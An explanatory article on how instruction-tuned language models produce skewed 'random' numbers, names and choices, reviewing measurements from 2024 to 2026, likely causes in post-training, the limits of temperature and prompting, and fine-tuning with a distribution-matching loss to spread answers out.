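# Skewed "random" answers from instruction-tuned language models, and fine-tuning to spread them out

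## Measuring how skewed a model's random answers are

Chat models are poor sources of random numbers, names and other arbitrary choices. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, a typical chat model gives one number far more often than one time in ten, and may never give some of the others. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) measured this skew in three open models and showed that a short round of extra training spreads the answers out. Later studies have found the same skew in newer models, including commercial ones. The skew matters to anyone who relies on a model for variety, for instance to invent people for a test dataset or to choose which quiz option should be correct.

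### From token probabilities to answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

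p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model writes 42 as two tokens, giving "4" a probability of 0.5 and "2" a probability of 0.8 after "4". Its answer will begin with 42 in 40% of conversations.

So a model doesn't need a random number generator, because the software makes the random draw. The model only has to supply the right probabilities, which for a number from 1 to 10 means a tenth each. Before the draw, the software divides the model's raw scores by a setting called the temperature. Values below 1 favour the most likely tokens even more, values above 1 flatten the differences, and a value of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues sampled at 1, so the skew they found comes from the models and not from the sampling.

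Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a network to predict text, which produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it gets, so it may follow a question with another question. Post-training on example conversations, human preferences and rewards then turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests. Nearly all the measurements below are of instruction-tuned models, because the test is itself a request. Base models spread their answers more evenly on this task. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) found this in all 15 pairs of models that allowed a comparison.

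### Four measures of skew

Write p for the model's distribution over answers and q for the target distribution, the probabilities that the answers ought to have. Entropy measures how spread out p is and needs no target:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same answer and 2.30 nats when ten answers are equally likely. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of choices, which is easier to picture. Coverage, a cruder measure, is the number of different answers in a fixed number of samples, usually 1,000 here.

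The other two measures compare the model with the target. KL divergence is

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It punishes omissions heavily, and becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that the target includes. Total variation distance is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of probability that sits on the wrong answers.

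Take a model that answers 5 in 60% of cases and shares the rest equally among the other nine numbers, at 4.4% each. Its entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 3.11 = 1.55, or about 4.7 effective choices where a fair draw would have ten. The number five has 0.5 too much probability and the other nine together have 0.5 too little, so the total variation distance is half of 1.0, or 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 × ln(0.1/0.044) = 0.55. Coverage, meanwhile, would almost certainly be a perfect ten out of ten in 1,000 samples, so it can miss a severe skew entirely. (Some later papers compute the KL divergence the other way round, as D(p ‖ q). That gives 0.75 for the same model, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

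Even a fair die looks uneven over a few throws. A perfect sampler would show a total variation distance of about 0.04 over 1,000 draws from ten numbers. Over 200 draws from a hundred numbers, it would show about 0.27 by chance alone, which could be mistaken for a serious fault. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) therefore subtracts the distance expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws, and calls the remainder excess TV.

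### The 2024 measurements

Zhang and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-7B-instruct, Meta's Llama-2-13B-chat and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-instruct with two prompts. One was "Generate a random number between 1 and 10." The other was a request for an English first name "chosen completely at random". Both included instructions to put the answer between curly braces and write no code, which made the answers easy to extract. The team drew 1,000 answers per model for each prompt.

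| | Entropy, numbers | Different numbers | Entropy, names | Different names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-instruct | 1.16 | 8 | 3.19 | 170 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 1.07 | 7 | 3.24 | 129 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 1.88 | 9 | 4.02 | 225 |
| Comparison distribution | 2.30 | 10 | 6.43 | 714 |

Gemma and Llama-2 both put more than 60% of their probability on the number five. They also spread the remainder unevenly, so their entropies are well below the 1.55 of the worked example, and each had about three effective choices. Mistral spread its answers more evenly, with between six and seven effective choices, though it chose the number eight more than a quarter of the time. No model produced all ten numbers in 1,000 tries. A fair ten-sided die has about a 2 in 10⁴⁵ chance of missing at least one face over that many throws.

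The models favoured certain names just as strongly. Gemma answered "Anya" about 40% of the time. Llama-2 gave "Aurora" about 100 times as often as American parents do, and Mistral gave "Avery" about 40 times as often.

That last comparison depends on what "a random name" means, since names have no obvious target distribution the way numbers from 1 to 10 do. The request could mean that every name should be equally likely, in which case "Mary" should come up no more often than a name only three people have. Or it could mean the name of a randomly chosen person, in which case common names should come up most often, and which names are common depends on the person's country and generation. Zhang and colleagues used the second meaning and drew a comparison sample from the US Social Security Administration's records of babies born in 2022. "Anya" did not occur in that sample. They call the sample's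 distribution "natural" but treat it only as a reasonable baseline.

The name results use entropy and coverage, which don't require a list of every valid answer. Neither measures whether the names are the right ones, so a model that spread its answers evenly over 700 absurd names would score very well. But the gap between 129 names and 714 is so wide that I doubt any sensible choice of target would close it.

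### One request or a thousand

A tester can ask a model for one number in each of a thousand fresh conversations, or ask once for a list of a thousand numbers. The two procedures give very different results. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tried both on 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their prompts named 15 target distributions, from a coin with a 70% bias to heavy-tailed curves. A model passed on a distribution if a statistical test at the 1% level did not distinguish its 1,000 numbers from a true sample.

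When models gave their answers in a list, the median model passed on one of the 15 distributions, and the best, GPT-4o, passed on six. When each answer came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models passed on none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only on the biased coin.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model can see its earlier numbers, which it can't in a fresh conversation. When it writes a list, it can steer away from numbers it has already given, so the list may come out fairly evenly spread although no single entry is a fair draw. But in the two models they followed over longer lists, the fit worsened once the lists went past about 1,000 numbers.

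With 1,000 numbers, a test will fail even a model that is only slightly off, so the pass rate is a strict measure. The distances show that these models were more than slightly off. For a number between 0 and 1, Zhao and colleagues report how far the model's numbers would have to move, on average, to match the target. This distance was around 0.01 for lists and 0.15 for separate requests, compared with 0.25 for a model that always answers 0.5.

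I think separate requests are the fairer test for most purposes, because people and programs mostly ask for one thing at a time. Zhao and colleagues also had six models write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, one per request, with an instruction to distribute the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-4o put the correct answer at B in 46.8% of its questions and at D in 5.5%, so a student who knew no medicine could get nearly half of them right by always answering B. The open model GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of its questions and at A in 4.5%.

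### Counting answers or computing them

All of these results come from counting. For a model whose weights are public there is another way, which is to read the probabilities off the model directly. Ansari did this for integers from 1 up to a maximum of between 5 and 100. For each integer n the method takes the token sequences that spell it, with and without a leading space, multiplies the token probabilities along each, and then multiplies by the probability that the model stops at that point:

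P(n) = Σ_v [ Π_i P(vᵢ | prompt, v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁) ] × P(stop | prompt, v)

where v runs over the spellings of n and i over the tokens in each. The stop factor is needed because "1" is also the beginning of "17". Without it, the probability for 1 would include conversations in which the model was on its way to 17, and the figures for different integers would overlap.

The valid rate is the sum of P(n) over all allowed integers, or the share of outputs that are a bare number in the range. Ansari divides by it to get the distribution over numbers, so when the valid rate is low, that distribution describes little of the model's output. Ansari leaves the base version of Mistral-7B out of the comparison because its valid rate is 2.7%. Its total variation distance from uniform, 0.061, would otherwise be the lowest in the study.

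To check the computed probabilities, Ansari drew 5,000 samples from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for numbers from 1 to 30 at a temperature of 0.7. The model's most likely number, 15, had a computed probability of 0.579 and a sampled frequency of 0.587. These agree closely, but the check covers only one model and one prompt. The method also leaves out unusual ways of splitting a number into tokens, such as "1" followed by "7" when the model has a single token for 17.

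Ansari's results look much like those of 2024. Ansari measured instruction-tuned models under two prompt formats, which gave 33 usable combinations of model and format. For numbers from 1 to 10, the favourite was 7 in 28 of the 33, and the median total variation distance was 0.74, compared with 0.5 in the worked example. For 1 to 100, the median was 0.84 and the favourite varied more, with 42 leading in 13 combinations. The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 4B put nearly all its probability on 17 when the range was 1 to 30.

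None of the models was larger than 8 billion parameters. Makers of commercial models do not publish the probabilities that the method needs, so researchers can only measure the skew in those models by counting their answers.

### Commercial models in 2026

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) made 200 calls per question to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It answered 42 in 78% of calls asking for a number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of calls asking for a number from 1 to 10. When asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. Five other families of models also strongly favoured certain answers, though not always the same ones.

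*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on 200 requests for an arbitrary choice, half of them with pictures. Each model got each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. The main score is the entropy divided by its maximum, so 1 is perfectly even and the worked example would get 0.67. On the English text requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.49, GPT 5.1 0.60 and Kimi K2.5 0.78.

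The results varied greatly with the language of the request. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78 in English and 0.18 in Chinese. GPT 5.1 answered heads in 84% of coin flips in English and 54% in Chinese, which over 50 flips is consistent with a fair coin. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly heads in French. A single score for a model is therefore of little use without the language it was measured in.

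Zheng and colleagues suppressed the models' written reasoning, so the scores describe only immediate answers. Some of the figures for large ranges are also puzzling. The paper gives most models scores above 0.87 for a random four-digit PIN, but by its own formula, 50 draws from 10,000 possibilities cannot score above 0.42. Zheng and colleagues must have calculated that item differently, and I would not rely on it.

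In the most recent systematic measurement, *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (1 September 2026), Żatuchin asked six commercial systems for six different numbers from 1 to 49, 200 times each, in four wordings.

| System | Valid answers | Different tickets | Share of commonest ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 200 | 8 | 50.5% |
| mistral-large | 188 | 24 | 26.6% |
| Perplexity sonar | 200 | 30 | 68.0% |
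| claude-sonnet-5 | 196 | 36 | 26.0% |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 200 | 36 | 38.0% |
| grok-4.5 | 200 | 93 | 22.5% |

There are almost 14 million possible tickets, and the chance that 200 fair draws would contain a repeat is about 1 in 700. The most common ticket from both gemini-3.7-flash and grok-4.5 was 7, 14, 23, 31, 42, 48. The prompt's wording affected the results, as its language did in the other study. When the prompt mentioned a lottery, grok-4.5's most common ticket made up 72% of its answers, compared with 8% when the wording was plainer.

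Żatuchin used each provider's default settings, whose temperatures are unknown, and did not check whether providers cache answers and return them when a prompt is repeated. Caching would produce repeated answers regardless of the model's probabilities. It could plausibly explain the results for gpt-5.6-luna, which gave only two to five different tickets per wording. It seems unlikely to explain those for grok-4.5, which gave 36 different tickets in 50 answers to one wording but still fell far short of a fair draw.

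The favourites are stable enough that Tomáš Bruckner, a researcher in Prague, has proposed identifying models by them, so that customers can tell whether a reseller has swapped an expensive model for a cheap one. *AI说不出的随机数，成了鉴别套壳大模型最好的照妖镜*, by the Chinese technology writer 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), reports that Bruckner asked 165 models for a number from 1 to 100, 30 times each. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. In a smaller test from November 2026, Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, forty fresh copies of one Claude model all answered the same question with 37.

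## Where the skew comes from, and what prompts and temperature can do about it

Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that GPT-2, a base model, is also far from uniform when it has to roll a die, so some of the skew is present before instruction tuning. Measuring how much post-training adds requires comparing the same model before and after it.

### Before and after instruction tuning

In all 15 of Ansari's pairs, the tuned model was less uniform than the base model, but the size of the change varied widely. For integers from 1 to 30, total variation distance from uniform rose least in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and most in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.135 to 0.966, just below the maximum of 0.967. Some base models come close to a fair draw. The base OLMo-2-7B had a distance of 0.063 and gave its most common number 4.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a fair draw.

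Tuning also changed which numbers the models avoid. For 1 to 100, base models gave multiples of 10 about 92% as often as a uniform draw would, and tuned models gave almost none. Base models already avoided the endpoints, returning 1 and 100 only about 0.4 times as often as the average number in between, and tuned models practically never returned them. People may avoid endpoints too. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka conjectured that people asked for a digit rule out 0 and 1 because they want to look spontaneous, but their account doesn't cover round numbers. Ansari suggests that post-training data may carry human habits into the models, but did not test this. Researchers could test it on OLMo-2, because its developers have published its whole training pipeline.

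West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions at two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They collected 1,500 numbers in the range 0–10 from each. The tuned versions diverged from a uniform distribution roughly ten times as much as the base models, or more. The base models already produced 7 most often, but their skew toward it was much weaker. Every 70-billion version was more skewed than its 8-billion counterpart.

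They also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their move probabilities. Per 100 rounds, the larger base model lost 15 more than it won, and Meta's own tuned version lost 50 more than it won.

### Which stage of training does it

Jang and colleagues asked base and tuned models from three families for single draws from five stated distributions, including a fair coin and a 70/30 choice. The mean total variation distance between the models' answers and the stated distributions was higher in the tuned models. It rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The distance fell in only one of the 15 individual comparisons, from 0.15 to 0.02 for Llama on the 70/30 choice.

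These comparisons have a weakness. Base models don't reliably follow a bare request, so Jang and colleagues gave them three worked examples, which the tuned models did not get. (Ansari's prompts differed in a similar way.) To rule out the prompt as the cause, they kept it fixed and changed only the weights. They took the difference between the tuned and base weights and added a multiple α of it to the base model:

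θ(α) = θ_base + α (θ_tuned − θ_base)

For Qwen2.5, the mean distance rose from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.459 at α = 1 and 0.519 at α = 1.25, which goes further than the developers' own tuning. OLMo-2 showed a similar rise. So the weights account for most of the effect, though the chat format seems to add a little, since the distance was 0.54 with Qwen's normal format.

More training doesn't narrow the answers by itself. Qwen2.5-Coder is the same base model trained on trillions more tokens, none of them meant to teach it to follow instructions. Its mean distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

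OLMo-2's developers released a checkpoint after every stage of post-training, so researchers can see where the skew builds up. The base model's mean distance was 0.236. It rose to 0.321 after supervised training on example conversations, to 0.411 after direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers), and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Each stage starts from the result of the one before, so we can't tell from these figures what any stage would do alone.

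The pattern varies. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the newer Olmo 3 through two lines of post-training that use the same three methods on different data. It measures how much 16 responses to the same prompt differ in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks such as summaries, stories and maths problems.

| Olmo 3 line | Change at supervised stage | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
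|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity. The Think line may lose so much diversity at the first stage because its supervised examples are reasoning traces from only two teacher models, whereas the Instruct line draws on a broader mix. But the Instruct line also starts from the supervised Think model, so the comparison isn't clean. A third line, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, kept 93% of the base model's diversity. These measurements cover whole texts, and random numbers might behave differently. Still, the results make it hard to attribute the skew in every model to one training method.

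### Typicality bias

The most developed explanation starts from the people who rate answers. *Verbalized Sampling*, a submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, proposes that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better, and calls this typicality bias. Developers use such ratings to define a reward, and then train the model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from a reference model. Write π_ref(y | x) for the probability that the reference model gives to answer y. If raters reward typicality with weight α (unrelated to the α above), then

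r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is the answer's real merit. If β is the strength of the penalty on drift, the best the model can do is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

All the numbers from 1 to 10 are equally good random numbers, so the second factor is the same for each and only the exponent matters. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, then γ is 6.7. A reference model that answers 7 in 15% of cases, and each other number in 9.4%, would then become one that answers 7 in 71%.

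The value 0.57 comes from real ratings. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and tests whether the more typical answer got the higher score for helpfulness. It did, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model measures typicality. (The value of β is only for illustration, so the 71% is too.)

Raters probably do have this typicality bias, but it can't be the whole explanation. According to its public description, the Mistral model that Jang and colleagues tested had supervised training but no reinforcement learning from human preferences, yet its mean distance more than doubled. In OLMo-2, about two fifths of the total rise came at the supervised stage, before any preference training. Some of that rise could still come indirectly from typicality bias, because developers often take supervised examples from other chat models,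 as Olmo 3's did.

The formula also predicts that a model will keep its favourite, because raising every probability to the same power doesn't change their order. This fits Ansari's results for 1 to 10, where 7, the usual favourite of the tuned models, already led in 11 of 16 base models. It doesn't fit the results for 1 to 30, where the favourite changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. The base version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 slightly less than a 1 in 30 chance, and sharpening could not turn that into the tuned model's near-certainty. Sharpening also wouldn't remove the multiples of 10, which base models give about as often as other numbers. Supervised training may create new favourites that preference training then sharpens, since the reference model is usually the supervised one. This would explain both sets of results, but no one has tested it directly on random answers.

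### Why raising the temperature fails

Even if tuning acts like a low temperature, raising the temperature may not correct the skew. At temperature T, two options whose raw scores differ by Δ nats come up in the ratio e^(Δ/T) to 1. A 70/30 split is a ratio of 2.33 to 1, so Δ/T has to be 0.85. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 70/30 choice, the gap was 14.75 nats, which would need a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that setting the rarer option would come up about once in 1,600 answers. An even split is impossible at any temperature, because dividing two unequal scores by the same number never makes them equal. Stating the probabilities in the prompt widened the gap, which was only 6.5 nats without them.

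Even if the interface allowed a temperature of 17, the output would be useless. Temperature applies to the whole vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense as an answer. Suppose there are 100,000 of those, each with a log-probability 25 nats below that of the most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, they almost never appear. At 17, each has nearly a quarter of the most likely answer's weight, and the two valid options together appear less than once in 10,000 answers.

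Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, observed this collapse in 12 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They asked for draws from named distributions at seven temperatures between 0.5 and 5. For most models, the share of valid answers held up to a temperature of 1.5 and then collapsed. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 99.0% at a temperature of 1 to 77.9% at 1.5, 17.7% at 2 and 0.1% at 3. At a temperature of 3, no model gave more than 30% valid answers.

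Raising the temperature improved the fit only slightly. For Qwen3-14B, the average distance between the model's numbers and the target, as a share of the target's width, fell from 0.246 at a temperature of 1 to 0.209 at 3. A modest increase is harmless for many models, but it is enough only for someone who wants slightly more variety and doesn't care how often each answer appears.

### Prompts that still ask for one answer

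Jang and colleagues also tried to talk GPT-4o out of its favourites, using 200 requests for each of five distributions.

| What the prompt adds or asks for | Mean total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain request for one draw) | 0.52 |
| A warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| Twenty example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| An algorithm for drawing an answer | 0.48 |
| A report of the model's own measured skew | 0.47 |
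| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| A list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| The probabilities themselves | 0.03 |

Careful instructions don't help, because even an explicit algorithm needs a random number to start from, and the model can't supply one. The algorithm here was to pick a number u between 0 and 1 and then choose the option whose range contains u. For a 70/30 choice, that means A if u is below 0.70 and B otherwise. GPT-4o followed the rule every time, but its values of u all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. Forbidding the favourite answer doesn't help much either, because a new favourite replaces it. When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o picked 37 in 52% of answers.

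A more promising approach is to vary the prompt between requests. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's favourite can depend on the order of the options. Given "left, right, up, down, fire", the models tested leaned towards "up", but when "up" and "down" came first, they leaned towards "left" and "right". If a model always chose the third option, shuffling the options at random before each request would make every option equally likely. Real models also favour some options regardless of position, so shuffling can remove only part of the skew.

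Jang and colleagues tried a version of this on survey questions, with GPT-4o playing 100 different respondents. Varying the option order, phrasing and layout reduced the distance between the model's answers and real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36. Varying only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. Paraphrasing also works for open questions, such as a person's occupation, where it raised entropy by an average of 0.98 nats across four open models. Paraphrasing is enough when the aim is variety, but it doesn't control the resulting proportions.

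String Seed of Thought, a prompting method by Misaki and Akiba, asks the model to write a random string first and then derive its answer from it. This is sensible in principle, because a string of 20 characters, each at least as unpredictable as a coin flip, would contain far more randomness than a choice among ten numbers needs. But the model has to follow the procedure accurately, and when Baldelli and colleagues tested it on the same 12 models, most could not. On six families of distributions, Qwen3-14B's error fell from 0.246 to 0.164, but its valid rate fell from 100% to 60%. Qwen3-4B's valid rate fell to 4%. GPT-OSS-20B did best, with clear improvements and 95% valid answers. Every answer also requires written reasoning, so the method suits strong reasoning models and people who need few draws.

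### Asking for the distribution

GPT-4o can hardly draw from a 70/30 distribution, but the last two rows of Jang and colleagues' table show that it can write down 0.7 and 0.3, and an ordinary program can then make the draw. The prompts in that test stated the target, so the model had little more to do than copy it. In a harder test, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how the public had answered 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Its estimates had a mean distance of 0.22 from the real results, which is much worse than the 0.03 in the earlier test but less than half the 0.46 that came from having it play respondents one at a time.

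A program that uses a list of draws has to pick an item from it at random. GPT-4o wrote its 20 draws in nearly the same order each time, so always taking the first item would bring back the skew.

*Verbalized Sampling* applies the same idea to answers that nobody can list in advance. Its prompts ask for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. In creative writing, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct request. Asking for too many answers at once lowers their quality. The method is enough when the model can estimate roughly what the distribution should be and the user can process several answers per request. It doesn't help if a program needs a single reply in a fixed format.

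### Restoring some of the base model

Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, replaced a continuous block of layers in an instruction-tuned model with the same layers from its base version, which requires the weights of both. They tried every block on 40 prompts for random digits or letters. Among the blocks that kept the rate of valid answers above 90% of the tuned model's, they chose the one with the highest entropy. The chosen block had six layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 11 in Gemma 2 9B and 16 in Qwen2.5 7B.

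The search takes an hour or less on one GPU without any training, and the resulting model needs no more compute to run. Restoring more layers generally increased the entropy and reduced the valid rate. The team also reports more varied stories and answers to open questions. But the method can only move a model back towards its base version, which is also skewed, and it can't target a particular distribution. It is a reasonable choice for someone who runs an open model and wants general variety.

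### Drawing the number outside the model

When the options and their probabilities are known, the simplest remedy is to have a program choose and give the model the result. Ansari recommends this for closed models. For open models, Ansari suggests rescaling the model's probabilities over the valid answers and sampling from those. This would eliminate invalid answers but not the skew, because the rescaled probabilities are the ones Ansari found to be skewed.

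The model can also do the conversion itself if the prompt contains a random number. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to turn it into a digit or a draw from a bell curve. The digits passed a statistical test for uniformity when the model had at least 4 billion parameters, and the bell-curve draws passed their test when it had at least 8 billion. When the models had to choose the starting number themselves, the bias returned.

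A model that uses code to make random draws can still repeat its results. In the same study, Gemini models wrote correct Python for a random draw but did not set a seed, and the environment that ran it appears to have used a fixed seed, so separate requests gave the same results. Telling the models to seed from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out that line of code.

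Such failures matter most when someone can exploit them. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, each with equal probability. An attacker who always chose the least-inspected server would have succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, compared with 75% against a fair draw. An external random generator removes this problem, but only because someone can list the four servers. There may be no such list for a random city or an invented patient.

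## Fine-tuning a model to match a chosen distribution

Fine-tuning changes the model's own probabilities, so it needs a list of options only during training, while a random generator outside the model needs one for every request. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used ordinary supervised training, except that each prompt had many right answers instead of one, and each answer had a weight.

### The loss

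Training starts from a prompt, such as a request for a random number from 1 to 10. The developer lists the valid answers and gives each a target probability, in this case 1/10.

No answer on the list may be the beginning of another. A model that writes numbers digit by digit has to write "1" before it can write "10", so "10" can never be more likely than "1", and the two can't each have a probability of a tenth. The solution is to add a token that marks the end of each answer. "1, end" and "1, 0, end" are then separate sequences, and training can make them equally likely. (A closing brace does the same job, since "{1}" is not the beginning of "{10}".)

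As before, p is the model's distribution and q the target. The loss is the cross-entropy between them:

L = −Σ q(y) ln p(y)

In ordinary fine-tuning, one answer has a target probability of 1 and the rest have zero. To see what the loss measures here, rewrite −ln p(y) as ln [q(y) / p(y)] − ln q(y), multiply by q(y) and add up over the answers:

L = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)] − Σ q(y) ln q(y) = D(q ‖ p) + H(q)

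So the loss is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the target. Zhang and colleagues print a minus sign before the entropy in the last line of their derivation, but it should be a plus, because −Σ q(y) ln q(y) is the entropy. The slip doesn't affect the method. The target's entropy doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the loss still minimises the KL divergence.

The model in the earlier example answers 5 in 60% of cases and each other number in 4.4%, so its loss is 0.1 × 0.51 + 0.9 × 3.11 = 2.85. The minimum loss is 2.30, the entropy of ten equally likely answers. The difference of 0.55 is the KL divergence worked out earlier.

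The loss also penalises invalid answers. If a share V of the model's outputs is valid, the loss is −ln V plus the loss the valid answers would have by themselves. A model that is perfectly even over the ten numbers but gives a valid answer only 80% of the time has a loss of 0.223 + 2.303 = 2.526. Training therefore improves both validity and evenness, unlike raising the temperature.

### What one training step does

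Suppose that each answer is a single token with a raw score z(y), which the model converts into a probability by taking e^z(y) and dividing by the total over all tokens. Because the target probabilities add up to 1, the loss becomes

L = −Σ q(y) z(y) + ln Σ e^z(y)

and its gradient with respect to each score is

∂L/∂z(y) = p(y) − q(y)

The gradient for each number's score is its probability minus its target, which is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for five and 0.044 − 0.1 = −0.056 for each of the other nine numbers. Training moves the scores against the gradient, so it lowers the score of five and raises the others. These changes shrink as the probabilities approach their targets and stop when they match. Tokens that aren't valid answers have a target of zero, so their scores always go down.

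An answer that the model almost never gives still gets an upward push of nearly 0.1, which matters because all three models from 2024 left out at least one number.

### When nobody can list the answers

There is no complete list of names, so Zhang and colleagues drew 200 from the US birth records and used them as the target. Baldelli and colleagues later examined the released training data and found that every target in it was uniform. Popular names were more likely to get onto the list, but every name on it had the same target probability.

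Fitting a list of 200 names perfectly would be harmful, because the loss reaches its minimum only when the model gives only those names. The model would then have memorised a small sample instead of learning to pick from a wide range of names. For numbers from 1 to 10, a perfect fit is the goal because the list contains every possible answer.

For tasks without a complete list, Zhang and colleagues therefore stop training once the loss is within 20% of its minimum. With 200 equally weighted names, the minimum is ln 200 = 5.30, so training would stop at 6.36. A model could reach that loss with only 35% of its answers spread evenly over the listed names and the other 65% going to any other names. Putting 35% of answers on the list adds −ln 0.35, or about 1.05, to the minimum loss.

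### LoRA and the training settings

Changing all the weights of a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of memory. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. A d × d weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B is d × r and A is r × d. If d = 10,000 and r = 4, W has 100 million fixed weights, and A and B together have 80,000 trainable ones.

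All the experiments used r = 4, and the trainable numbers came to less than 0.1% of each model's parameters. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was 5 × 10⁻⁵, and each batch had 32 examples. The experiments took about 50 hours in total on a single A100 GPU. Zhang and colleagues also tried prefix-tuning, which trains a set of artificial input vectors, and an automatic search for a better prompt, but found LoRA much more effective.

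They trained for "up to 50 steps over all target prompts", which could mean 50 updates in total or 50 passes through the prompts. The second reading is probably the better assumption for a replication. Baldelli and colleagues re-implemented the method with one update per prompt and 1,300 updates in total, which would be 50 passes through 26 prompts.

### Results on the trained tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained each model separately on numbers and on names, and then repeated their first measurements.

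| | Entropy, numbers | Entropy, names | Different names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-instruct | 1.16 → 2.28 | 3.19 → 5.69 | 170 → 442 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 1.07 → 2.29 | 3.24 → 5.83 | 129 → 490 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 1.88 → 2.30 | 4.02 → 5.78 | 225 → 479 |
| Comparison distribution | 2.30 | 6.43 | 714 |

After fine-tuning, all three models produced all ten numbers. Mistral's entropy is consistent with uniform random draws. Gemma's is slightly too low for chance to explain over 1,000 draws, but it is still equivalent to 9.8 equally likely choices. Without fine-tuning, the models would have needed a temperature above 10 to reach the same entropies, far beyond the point where their output becomes nonsense.

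Fine-tuning raised the models' effective choices for names from between 24 and 56 to between 296 and 340, still well short of the roughly 620 in the comparison sample of birth records. The models had not simply memorised the training list, since most of the names they gave were not on it, and a model that knew only the list could have given at most 200 different names.

Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning carried over to prompts the model had not been trained on. They trained Llama-2 on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, then tested it with five other wordings and other upper limits. The answers stayed close to uniform, for example from 1 to 45. Llama-2 writes numbers digit by digit, and 11% of the numbers from 1 to 100 begin with a 9, compared with only 2% of those from 1 to 45. So the model must have adjusted its first digit to the range in the prompt.

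Zhang and colleagues also tried ranges that started anywhere from 1 to 900, such as 154 to 204. The entropy of the answers was still much higher than the starting model's, though they don't describe these answers as near-uniform.

The method also works on newer models. Baldelli and colleagues trained four newer models on the 2024 data, which covers six kinds of request, including names, fruits and dates. The table shows the average entropy over the listed answers as a share of its maximum.

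| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.57 | 0.95 |

These scores come from the same prompts as the training, so they show only that the models can learn the targets.

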